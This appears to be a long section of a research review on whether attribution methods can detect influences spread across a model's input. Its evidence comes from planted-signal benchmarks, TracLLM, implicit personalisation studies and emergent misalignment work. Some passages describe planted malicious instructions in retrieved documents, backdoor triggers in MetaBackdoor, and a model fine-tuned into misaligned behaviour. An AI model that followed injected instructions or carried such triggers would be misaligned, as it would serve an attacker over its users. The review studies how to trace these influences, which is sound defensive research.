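A low faithfulness score can come from a bad attribution method or from a pattern that no list of scores could capture. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by planting a signal, because they know which part of the input should get the credit. Many of these tests plant something small, such as one sentence in a long text or a tag on an X-ray. The main tests with a more diffuse signal use images.

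### A password in a long text

The retrieval test known as the needle in a haystack hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model about it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, used it to test attribution methods. In their example, the long text mentions a weekend on an island off the coast of Maine, the hidden sentence gives "Yin" as the password to the zone of Hagazin, and the prompt ends by asking for that password. Once the model had answered correctly, they attributed "Yin" to the tokens of the prompt and measured the share of the scores that went to the parts they considered relevant:

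hit ratio = (scores of system prompt, hidden sentence and question) / (scores of all tokens)

The table shows some of the results for Mistral-7B, averaged over positions of the hidden sentence. The first column of results is for a baseline that gives every token the same score.

| Tokens in the prompt | Equal scores | Gradient | TokenSHAP | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2% | 10.2% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 45.3% |
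| 3,000 | 2.4% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 14.4% | 27.8% |
| 5,000 | 1.4% | 2.4% | 6.4% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 5.6% | 15.4% |

TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from sampled subsets. AT2, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns from removals how much weight to give each part of the model's attention. ABO is the researchers' own method. The comparison also included gradient × input and two methods based on the model's internal states and attention. None of these three did better than AT2 at 10,000 tokens. At that length, every established method gave more than 94% of its total score to the unrelated text. Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the score went to that text. In one heatmap from AT2, much of the score on unrelated text fell on punctuation and on common words such as "the" and "of".

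Zhang and colleagues describe a steep collapse beyond about 1,000 tokens. This happens partly because longer prompts add irrelevant tokens, while the number of relevant ones stays at about 72. AT2 scored the average relevant token 3.3 times as high as the average irrelevant one with 1,000 tokens, and 8.2 times as high with 10,000. So AT2 separated the two kinds of token better in the longer prompt, but the tiny scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens added up to far more than the larger scores of the 72 relevant ones. The plain gradient hardly separated the two kinds at either length, with a ratio of about 1.5.

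A ranking can therefore be useful even if most of the total score goes to the wrong tokens. In another test, the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long contexts and asked Qwen3-14B questions about those contexts. With half the tokens deleted, accuracy was 81.2% using AT2 scores and 45.5% when every token had the same score. With 90% deleted, accuracy was 56.0% and 3.6%, respectively.

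The result is more worrying for detecting distributed influence. If a method spreads most of its scores thinly over a passage that has no effect, the same pattern can't be evidence that another passage works through many small effects.

The hit ratio is also rather easy to score well on. The question counts as relevant, so a method that gave all its credit to the question would reach 100% without finding the password.

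Attention bias optimisation (ABO) adds an adjustable amount to the attention that each token receives and searches for the amounts that make the answer most probable. A penalty keeps most of these amounts small. The penalty suits a signal that occupies one sentence, but like the sparsity penalty in ContextCite, it could suppress hundreds of weak cues. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test mainly covers retrieval.

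### Is the unrelated text really irrelevant?

The test assumes that the unrelated text has no influence on the answer. This assumption is fairly safe when the model only has to copy a password, but a correct answer doesn't prove it. If the unrelated text lowers the probability of "Yin" from 99.9% to 98%, the answer stays the same while its log-odds fall by 3. Du and colleagues found that length alone can make a model answer wrongly. The unrelated text also determines the hidden sentence's position, which can affect the answer. When Zhang and colleagues hid three sentences with different passwords in one prompt, models favoured whichever came first.

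The assumption is much riskier for opinions and preferences. Suppose the same prompt ended by asking whether the model would rather live by the sea or in the mountains. The weekend on the island might well affect the answer, so a method that gave the passage most of the credit could be right and still get a low hit ratio. If the unrelated text were one of Boix-Adsera and Tessler's animal lists and the question were about 5 and 7, the words that move the answer would count as errors in the hit ratio.

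Researchers could check the assumption by swapping in other texts of the same length and measuring the change in log-odds. A few dozen runs would be enough to show whether the influence is small compared with that of the hidden sentence.

### Clues of a few words, and missing words

In 2021, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues published a protocol for testing whether attribution methods find shortcuts planted in the training data of text classifiers. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in that data but is unrelated to the task. According to a summary in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), how well a method worked depended on the task, the shortcut and other properties of the data. Success with one planted word is therefore weak evidence that a method will find another kind of cue.

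The result can also depend on the baseline. *XU-RS* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a measure of a model's uncertainty on one synthetic medical question. The question contains an eight-token test result that distinguishes between two plausible answers. With 128 other prompts as baselines, the test result received 2.1% of the attribution, less than its 3.9% share of the 205 tokens. With a matched prompt as the baseline, it received 52.6%. Tokens that are identical in both prompts automatically get zero, so the matched baseline divides the attribution among fewer tokens. The paper treats the two calculations as different tasks and doesn't present the larger figure as an improvement.

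A cue can also be something missing from the text. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ only slightly, so they knew where a sentence had gained or lost a positive or negative tone. They scored internal features of GPT-2 Small, not tokens. Attribution recovered inserted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.792, but for deletions it reached only 0.520, barely above chance. Token attribution may do even worse on absences, because missing text has no token to score. For example, some sentences in one of Boix-Adsera and Tessler's stories lack a full stop.

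### A blur in the background

Adebayo and colleagues planted both compact and diffuse signals in images. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty. They counted a model as reliant on a signal if adding the signal moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and as normal if each signal moved fewer than 10%.

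They then compared the models' heatmaps with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the planted signal. On their similarity index, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for hand X-rays (SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image):

| Planted signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
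| Blurred background | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

For knees and dogs, no method scored above 0.35 on the blur. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because an appendix table lists values between 0.49 and 0.92 for the blur on a measure the paper doesn't define.

The tag is like the label "writes in Alemannic German dialect", which is in one place and easy to recognise once highlighted. The blur is closer to the misspelling rate. Even if a heatmap correctly highlighted the whole background, the user could not tell from it that sharpness was what mattered, since the background also has colours, shapes and textures.

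The methods also raised false alarms. When a normal model received an image with a tag, its heatmap still scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to the ideal heatmap for a model that relied on the tag. Anyone who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that the model was using it.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. A model that relied on a planted signal got a median rating of 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. A normal model got a median of 4 with heatmaps. Telling participants about possible planted signals did not change either model's median rating with heatmaps. The heatmaps may have made people slightly more cautious about the faulty model, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and the researchers conclude that these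 participants did not clearly reject it.

### Information that people may not see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations contain useful information even if people can't see it. For each planted signal, they trained 200 image classifiers, half of which relied on the signal. They computed heatmaps with Integrated Gradients and used those from 140 of the models to train another classifier to predict whether the model behind a heatmap relied on the signal. They tested this classifier on heatmaps from the other 60 models.

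One planted signal was random noise added to every pixel. The classifier was right 72% of the time on one set of simple shapes and 99% on another. With a small square as the signal, it was right 80% and 100% of the time. Noise over the whole image was therefore somewhat harder to detect than a compact signal, but accuracy was still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

This doesn't contradict the user study. The classifier was trained on 140 models for which the answer was already known, whereas a developer usually has one model and no such examples. The classifier also detects only whether a model relies on the signal, not where the signal is or what it looks like. Accuracy was still 61% and 98% on images that had no noise and came from classes with no link to it, so the heatmaps of the two kinds of model must differ in ways other than highlighting the noise. Perhaps learning the shortcut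 changes what else a model learns.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity index. In a simple test with two shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal, while perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had reported values below 0.005 for natural images, so the index seems to depend heavily on the kind of picture or on how it is computed. An ideal heatmap for a tag is mostly empty, while one for a blur fills the background, and this alone may affect the scores. The finding that blur is harder is plausible, but the table above may not show how much harder. The results with noise don't resolve this, because Cardozo and colleagues didn't test a blur.

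### Two shapes that matter only together

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, planted a signal in images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image contains a T shape and an L shape in fixed places, each lighter or darker than the background. Images where both shapes are lighter or both are darker belong to one class, and the rest belong to the other, so neither shape alone gives any information about the class. This rule is XOR, which is parity for two inputs. Each shape covers at least 256 pixels, so the signal is also spread out within each shape.

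Although the rule is a parity rule, methods that score single parts should be able to find the shapes. Suppose a lighter shape has the value +1, a darker one −1 and one that blends into the background 0, and the model outputs the product of the two shapes' values. If both shapes are lighter, the output is 1, and erasing either one lowers it to 0. Leave-one-out therefore gives each shape a score of 1, and the Shapley value gives each 1/2. The ten quotation marks are different because removing one reverses the effect of the others instead of setting the output to 0.

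Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on networks that had learned this rule almost perfectly. When the background was smoothed noise, an edge detector that doesn't use the model beat nearly all of them. Results also varied greatly with the type of network, and no method was best in every case.

The researchers blame suppressor variables, which are inputs that have no association with the label but help a model remove noise. In a simple example, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is noise. A model can recover the signal by computing x₁ − x₂. Smoothed noise has a similar effect because a background pixel next to a shape contains some of the noise that covers the shape. Clark and colleagues count attribution to such pixels as an error.

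But x₂ does influence the model, since removing it changes the output from s to s + d. Attribution methods that measure the effect of removal should therefore give it credit. The benchmark scores methods on whether they find the inputs associated with the correct label, but someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave an answer needs to know which inputs changed the output. In some of the apparent failures, the method may have correctly identified those inputs. The password test has a similar problem, because the researchers also decide in advance that the background should get no credit.

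A follow-up paper, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025), introduces PatternLocal. This method fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour near one image, then uses real training images to find which pixels vary together with the formula's output. In the example above, x₂ doesn't vary with x₁ − x₂, so it gets no credit. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on XOR. When the shapes could move and rotate on smoothed noise, simple edge detectors still did as well or better.

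Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings against the known answers for a separate set of images, which is impossible when the true cause is unknown. PatternLocal also needs representative training data near the input, and inputs that line up with one another. Prompts rarely do, since the tenth word of one has nothing to do with the tenth word of another. Because PatternLocal is designed to remove credit from suppressors, it could also miss text that influences an answer without being associated with it in the training data.

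### A test for text

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) qualitatively compared how Integrated Gradients handled two kinds of planted trigger. When the trigger was a word, the method pointed to that word. When the trigger was the text's length, which is a property of the whole text, the method pointed only to a region of the text.

A brief literature search found no full test of removal, Shapley, gradient and interaction methods on a planted textual cue that is both distributed and non-literal. Such a test could use prompts with 40 one-word slots, followed by a question with two possible answers. Each slot would also have a replacement word, so that the prompt never has a gap and all methods can use the same replacements. The testers would state in advance what the scores explain, as Nguyen recommends for any attribution. Here, the scores would explain the log-odds of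 the two answers when the model answers without reasoning first.

In most versions, ten of the slots would be active and thirty inert. The ten active slots allow 1,024 combinations, few enough that the testers could run them all and measure how the words combine instead of assuming it. They would also swap the inert words, in random groups and all together, to check that they have no effect. For 100 prompts, measuring the active slots would take about 100,000 short runs, a little more than twice what SPEX uses to explain a single long prompt.

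| Version | What produces the shift | Correct location | Correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each active word adds about a tenth | The ten active words | Each swap removes about a tenth |
| Redundant | Any one active word is enough | The ten active words | Nothing changes until all ten are gone |
| Whole-text | The share of misspelled words | No agreed answer | The shift follows the share, whichever words are misspelled |
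| No effect | Nothing | None | No swap changes the output |

Testers could take the animals for the additive version from Boix-Adsera and Tessler's fitted effects. For the redundant version, they could use Zur and colleagues' statement that the model loves the number 23, which made "cat" its likely favourite animal. They could put the number in ten places, provided the measurements confirm that one is enough. For the whole-text version, they would move the misspellings from word to word and check that the output stays roughly the same. If no natural cue is clean enough, they could use a small model designed to follow the chosen rule, though this would be less realistic.

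The version with no effect is needed because attribution methods have their own biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that methods differ in which words and positions they favour. When classifiers had to recognise causal statements, one combination of method and model mostly picked causal verbs, while another also picked punctuation and words such as "the".

Each meaning of "finding" an influence needs its own pass mark:

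- **Detecting:** The testers add up the absolute scores and choose an alarm threshold using some of the no-effect prompts. A method passes a version if it raises the alarm for at least 95% of the prompts with a cue and at most 5% of the remaining no-effect prompts.
- **Locating:** On average, at least nine of the ten highest-scoring words must be active. A random ranking would get 2.5. The whole-text version has no mark here.
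- **Describing:** The scores must predict the output after swaps of one, three, five, seven, nine and all ten active words. The average error must stay below a tenth of the full shift at each of these steps.

The marks are a matter of judgement, but the mark for detection should be strict because another check needs far less compute. Replacing all 40 words at once takes two runs and would reveal the shift in every version except the one with no effect.

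The description mark applies at each step because an average over all combinations can hide a complete failure. In an ideal redundant version, any one of the ten words is enough to produce the whole shift. Leave-one-out therefore gives every word a score of zero, which is correct for every combination except the swap of all ten words, where it misses the whole shift. Those scores should fail. Shapley values of 0.1 per word locate the words correctly, but they should fail too, because they imply that each swap removes a tenth of the shift.

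The whole-text version needs one more step because correcting ten misspelled words one at a time lowers the error rate by equal amounts, as in the additive version. The testers could distinguish the two versions by adding 40 correctly spelled words to the prompt. If the model responds only to the rate, this halves the shift, whereas based on scores attached to the ten misspelled words, they would expect no change. The added text must be otherwise neutral, and the testers would have to check that length alone doesn't affect the model.

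Adebayo and colleagues' results also suggest that the people who apply the methods should not know what the cue is. Replacing each misspelled word with its correct form reveals the cue. A second round should therefore use a general replacement, such as deletion, chosen without knowing the cue. The difference between the two rounds would show how much a method's success depends on someone having guessed the cue.

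## What can find the influence when no single token stands out?

Even without a guess about the cue, one can reword everything at random and use a regression to find the wordings that matter.

### Rewriting every sentence at random

Boix-Adsera and Tessler used ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large coefficients, on 12,000 of the 10²⁰ possible versions of their twenty-sentence story.

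The fit has 20 × 10 = 200 coefficients, one for each paraphrase, plus a constant. Only 181 of these 201 numbers are independent. If all ten coefficients for a sentence rise by 0.5 and the constant falls by 0.5, every prediction stays the same, so the data determine only nine differences per sentence. Each paraphrase appears in about 1,200 of the sampled stories. If the log-odds vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 1, the average for one paraphrase has a standard error of 1/√1,200, or about 0.03, so an effect of 0.1 is easy to detect. Including interactions between every pair of sentences would take another 190 × 81 = 15,390 coefficients, more than the number of prompts.

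To explain one particular story, we can subtract the average coefficient of each sentence's ten paraphrases from the coefficient of the sentence as written. The difference estimates how far that wording moves the answer compared with a random rewording.

Deletion can miss such an effect completely. Suppose mentioning a breeze lowers the log-odds by 0.3, and calling it "a mild zephyr" raises them by 0.3. The two effects cancel, so deleting the sentence changes nothing and leave-one-out gives it a score of 0. If the sentence is reworded to mention the breeze without that phrase, the log-odds fall by 0.3, which is the effect of the phrase.

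The paraphrases have to keep the meaning, but some of these change it slightly. The original story's "weathered" bench is "dilapidated" in one version and "rickety" in another, so part of a coefficient may reflect the bench's condition.

Random rewriting shares a weakness with random removal because both mostly test mixtures. If each sentence of the ornate story has one plain and one ornate version, about half the sentences in a random story are ornate, and each ornate word scores 0.246, as before. But if only one paraphrase in ten is ornate, about two of 12,000 random stories will contain the necessary six ornate sentences, and the fit will detect no effect. Boix-Adsera and Tessler partly addressed this by also sampling prompts that favored wordings with high coefficients or wordings with low ones. The measured log-odds often followed the additive formula far beyond the range of the random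 prompts, where a threshold would have appeared as a jump.

Rewording might also remove an influence. Boix-Adsera and Tessler doubt that this is easy, because the animals kept their effects when the text around the list changed, but that experiment didn't change the animals. The two extreme prompts are about ten standard deviations apart, and a random story usually lies within one or two of the average. So if the additive formula holds, randomly choosing new paraphrases for all twenty sentences should undo most of a shift that came from paraphrases. This wouldn't help with the animal list, because a faithful paraphrase would still name the same animals.

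### Narrowing down a long context

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) starts with large blocks of text and narrows them down to single passages. The user chooses K, the number of passages to report. With K = 5 and 200 passages, TracLLM divides the context into eight groups of 25, scores each group (for instance with Shapley values), keeps the best five and deletes the rest. It then halves the remaining groups and repeats the process until each group is a single passage. This takes six rounds with at most ten groups each. With 20 random orders per round, the Shapley values need about 1,200 runs of the model, compared with 4,000 for scoring all 200 passages directly. The later runs also take less compute because the prompt keeps getting shorter.

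In one test, the researchers inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words and had each method select five passages. Any one copy could produce the attacker's answer, as with the dialect words in the job application.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
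| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |

The last method measures how probable the answer is when the model sees only one passage at a time. For redundant passages it is as good as TracLLM and a hundred times faster. But it should fail when passages affect the answer only in combination, so Wang and colleagues tested it on planted pairs of texts. One text stated Bob's favourite phrase, and the other told the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. On GPT-4o-mini, TracLLM found 95% of the planted passages, while scoring each passage on its own found 14%. With a similar pair of false documents, the figures were 91% and 36%. TracLLM's precision was 0.43 and 0.36, which is about as high as possible when a method always returns five passages and roughly two are responsible.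 The comparison didn't include ContextCite or ordinary Shapley values, which can also detect pairs.

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley values finds all the responsible passages if any one of them is enough to produce the output or if all of them are necessary. This requires K, the number of groups TracLLM keeps at each step, to be at least the number of responsible passages. K = 5 is too small for the LIGHTHOUSE poem, whose acrostic needs all ten lines. TracLLM starts with the lines in eight groups and discards three groups, which breaks the acrostic and makes every later score zero. A small K is less of a problem when passages are redundant, because one can remove the five that TracLLM returns and run it again until the answer changes. For ten copies of a malicious instruction, this took 2.1 runs on average and found 80% of the affected passages.

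If a thousand words contribute equally, the final list of five is almost meaningless. The first-round scores are more useful, since similar scores across the eight groups would indicate that the influence is spread through the whole text. A user who suspects distributed influence should look at those scores before the search discards most of the context.

TracLLM also averages only the highest 20% of a group's effects across orders, rather than all of them. If we apply this to single tokens in the test cases, the animals still score 0.1 each, but tokens in all three threshold cases rise from 0.1 to 0.5, because each has an effect of 1 in a tenth of the orders and 0 in the rest. The quotation marks rise from 0 to 1. So this average detects parity, which Shapley values miss, and separates additive influence from thresholds. However, averaging only the highest effects inflates noise. A token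 whose effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a score of about 0.14, far more than a weak token's real contribution of 0.004.

### Groups that can't be separated

*Shapley Sets* reports one score for tokens that interact and doesn't divide it among them. In its example of x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where Shapley values give each input 1, the pair of x₂ and x₃ scores 2. Two sets A and B count as interacting if

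| v(A and B) − v(B) − v(A) | > ε

where ε is a threshold that allows for small deviations. The search tests one token against all the others together. If they interact, it splits the others into halves and tests each half, which brings the number of tests down to roughly n log n.

In the job application, this gives one group of ten dialect words with a score of 1. That is a better description than ten separate scores of 0.1, because it shows that the words' effects don't simply add up. The LIGHTHOUSE letters also belong in one group by definition, but the search would miss them. The first letter interacts with the other nine together, and once the search splits those nine, neither half is enough to complete the word. So v stays at 0 in every test, and the first letter appears to be independent. The same happens to the other letters, so all ten end up with separate scores of 0.

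The method also assumes that the model's output splits into independent parts, but in a language model nearly everything interacts a little. Pairs of animals accounted for roughly a tenth of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, so a low ε would merge much of the list into one group and a high ε would leave ten separate animals. *Shapley Sets* reports that the groups can depend strongly on ε. Its experiments use artificial functions with a few variables and small tabular datasets, so there is no evidence yet that the method works on prompts.

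### Changing the writer's apparent background

When an influence comes from the whole text, it may be better to change the whole text than single tokens. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, study models that infer a user's background from the writing and adapt their answers to it. In their example, the American spelling in "What color is a football?" suggests a brown ball, and "colour" suggests a black and white one.

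Nobody can simply set the background that a model has inferred, so Jin and colleagues change it indirectly:

1. Take a text typical of one background, such as American English.
2. Rewrite it in the style of another background while keeping the meaning.
3. Give both versions to the model and measure the difference between the answers.
4. Repeat this for many texts and test whether the differences could be due to chance.

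For numerical scores, the test randomly flips the sign of each difference thousands of times and counts how often the average is as large as the real one. The method needs two answers per text, however long the text is. It gives an average effect over many texts but does not explain any particular answer.

The spelling and vocabulary of the question significantly affected the answers of all seven models on 1,650 questions whose answers differ between the United States and Britain. In another experiment, the user first stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and then asked about something else, such as vaccines. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9.5 percentage points for six of the eight models. The false belief is stated in a single sentence, so ordinary deletion should find its influence too.

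The third experiment asked for essays, with the task written in standard American English, African American English or the English of a second-language learner. The paper reports an effect on essay quality only for Alpaca, an early open model, but six of the seven models meet its own threshold of a p-value below 0.017 on at least one of the three comparisons. The differences for the other five are small, at most 0.32 points compared with 1.11 for Alpaca. Some of the differences may also have arisen because the rewriting changed the task itself. In the paper's example, a request for "specific reasons to support your answer" becomes the less demanding "Why you say that?"

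Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a rewrite can change the meaning, and that the model may infer a different background from the one they intended. *RATE* (2024) partly addresses the first problem. It measures how features such as sentiment affect reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. It rewrites each text to change the feature, then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites should cancel many of the accidental changes, since both have been through the rewriter.

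The second, harder problem is that the method treats any difference in the answers as an effect of the inferred background, but wording can affect a model directly. OLMo-2's answers changed with dialect even though it never identified the writers as Black. Tonneau and colleagues also found that the choice of signal mattered more than the group it stood for. Across questions, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, while different types of signal gave a correlation of only about 0.66 for users of the same race. So a test with dialect mostly measures the effect of dialect, and a name may not have the same effect. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) has since applied the idea of implicit personalisation to politics, comparing ChatGPT's answers to users whose political orientation it could infer.

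### Measuring the shift inside the model

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) looked for the combined effect of such cues inside the model. They generated conversations with one cue, such as a reference to Kwanzaa, in each of five user turns, and matching conversations with neutral remarks instead. Both versions ended with a request for five films. They then measured how much the model's internal activations at the last token of the request differed between the two versions, in layers they had found to carry the cue's effect.

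The size of this difference correlated with how much the recommendations changed. For cues associated with Black users, the correlation over 50 pairs of conversations ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across five models. Cues associated with White users didn't significantly change any model's recommendations, and the correlations were at most 0.34. Removing the matching direction from the activations often suppressed a cue's influence, and worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics. But removing one cue's influence without affecting another's worked only for some models and attributes.

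When cues for two attributes appeared together, their internal effects roughly added up, but the change in the films' plots was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate changes. This could mean the cues partly replace each other. The shortfall may also come from the measure. A distance between two lists of films is never negative, so any change from rewording alone would count towards both separate effects, and therefore twice in their sum.

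This approach needs no scores for individual tokens, so it suits a cue that is spread over a whole conversation. It does require access to the model's activations and a neutral conversation for comparison, and whoever writes that conversation needs some idea of what the cue is.

### Pooling token scores over training data

Token scores have identified a plausible non-literal cause in training data. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, studied emergent misalignment in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice. They wanted to know which words of the advice had taught the model to behave badly on other subjects. They scored each token by how much the training had raised its log-probability:

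score = ln P(token after training) − ln P(token before training)

This takes only a few forward passes per example, with no removals or gradients. Across 6,849 answers totaling 409,330 tokens, the highest-scoring 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total positive score.

Medical terms made up 2.9% of the tokens but only 0.44% of the score among the top 1%. Overconfident words, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", made up 5.3% of the tokens and 12.9% of that score. Rare tokens tend to score higher, so Masud and Parvez repeated the comparison among tokens that were about equally predictable before training. The overconfident words were still overrepresented in Llama, but mostly not in Qwen2.5-7B.

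The researchers then trained smaller models on the same answers but removed the highest-scoring 40% of the tokens from the training objective. These tokens stayed in the text, but the model no longer learned to predict them. It then answered eight non-medical questions, 100 times each:

| Training | Misaligned answers, Llama 1B | Misaligned answers, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
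| Without a random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Without the highest-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The scores clearly picked out tokens that matter, but it is less certain that overconfidence is the reason. The high-scoring 40% contains more than seven times as many tokens as all the confident words combined, and Masud and Parvez did not remove the confident words by themselves. High-scoring tokens are also harder to predict, so leaving them out removes more of the training signal than leaving out random ones, and the smaller models may have learned less as a result. Against this explanation, Llama's predictions of medical terms were only slightly worse than with a random 40% left out, while its predictions of confident words were much worse. The experiment used one training run per condition and one kind of bad advice.

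Here the same few words recur in thousands of answers. Someone with a single prompt would first need many other prompts that shift the model in the same way.

### Putting the influence into words

A hidden influence may be easier to understand as a sentence than as a set of scores. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tried to put the influence in subliminal learning into words. They used number sequences from a model whose system prompt told it to love a certain animal. Their method, SALVE, searches for a system prompt that makes those sequences as probable as possible.

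SALVE first learns a soft prompt, a list of 128 vectors that takes the place of the system prompt and need not correspond to any words. It then asks the same model to repeat its system prompt. The replies are unreliable, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of twelve rounds, it samples 64 possible continuations, tests how well each resulting prompt predicts 256 of the sequences, and keeps the best four. This requires nearly 200,000 predictions, in addition to training the vectors.

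Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times for each of four animals, and 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. With these prompts in place, Qwen2.5-7B gave that animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original prompts and 4% with no prompt. An earlier method that also asks the model to put a soft prompt into words named the animal in 17 of 20 runs. Seven other prompt-search methods never named it. Several of them found strings that predicted the numbers fairly well but were gibberish, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a readable explanation.

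SALVE also worked on real preference data, from which the researchers had selected examples that subtly encourage flattery or malice. For almost all of the models tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another model could often guess the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly selected data almost never made this possible. Some of the recovered text was invented, though, such as a judgement about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery. Hu and colleagues also warn that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect. Another limitation is that all their datasets were built to carry a hidden trait.

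A single prompt provides much less evidence for such a search. If a list of animals moves a model's answer from 7 to 5, countless other texts would have the same effect, including "answer 5". A researcher would have to add the same list to hundreds of different questions and look for a short text that shifts all the answers in the same way. If the wasps, vipers and hornets in the list affect the answers through a shared association with danger, that text might mention danger. If each animal has its own unrelated effect, there may be no description shorter than the list.
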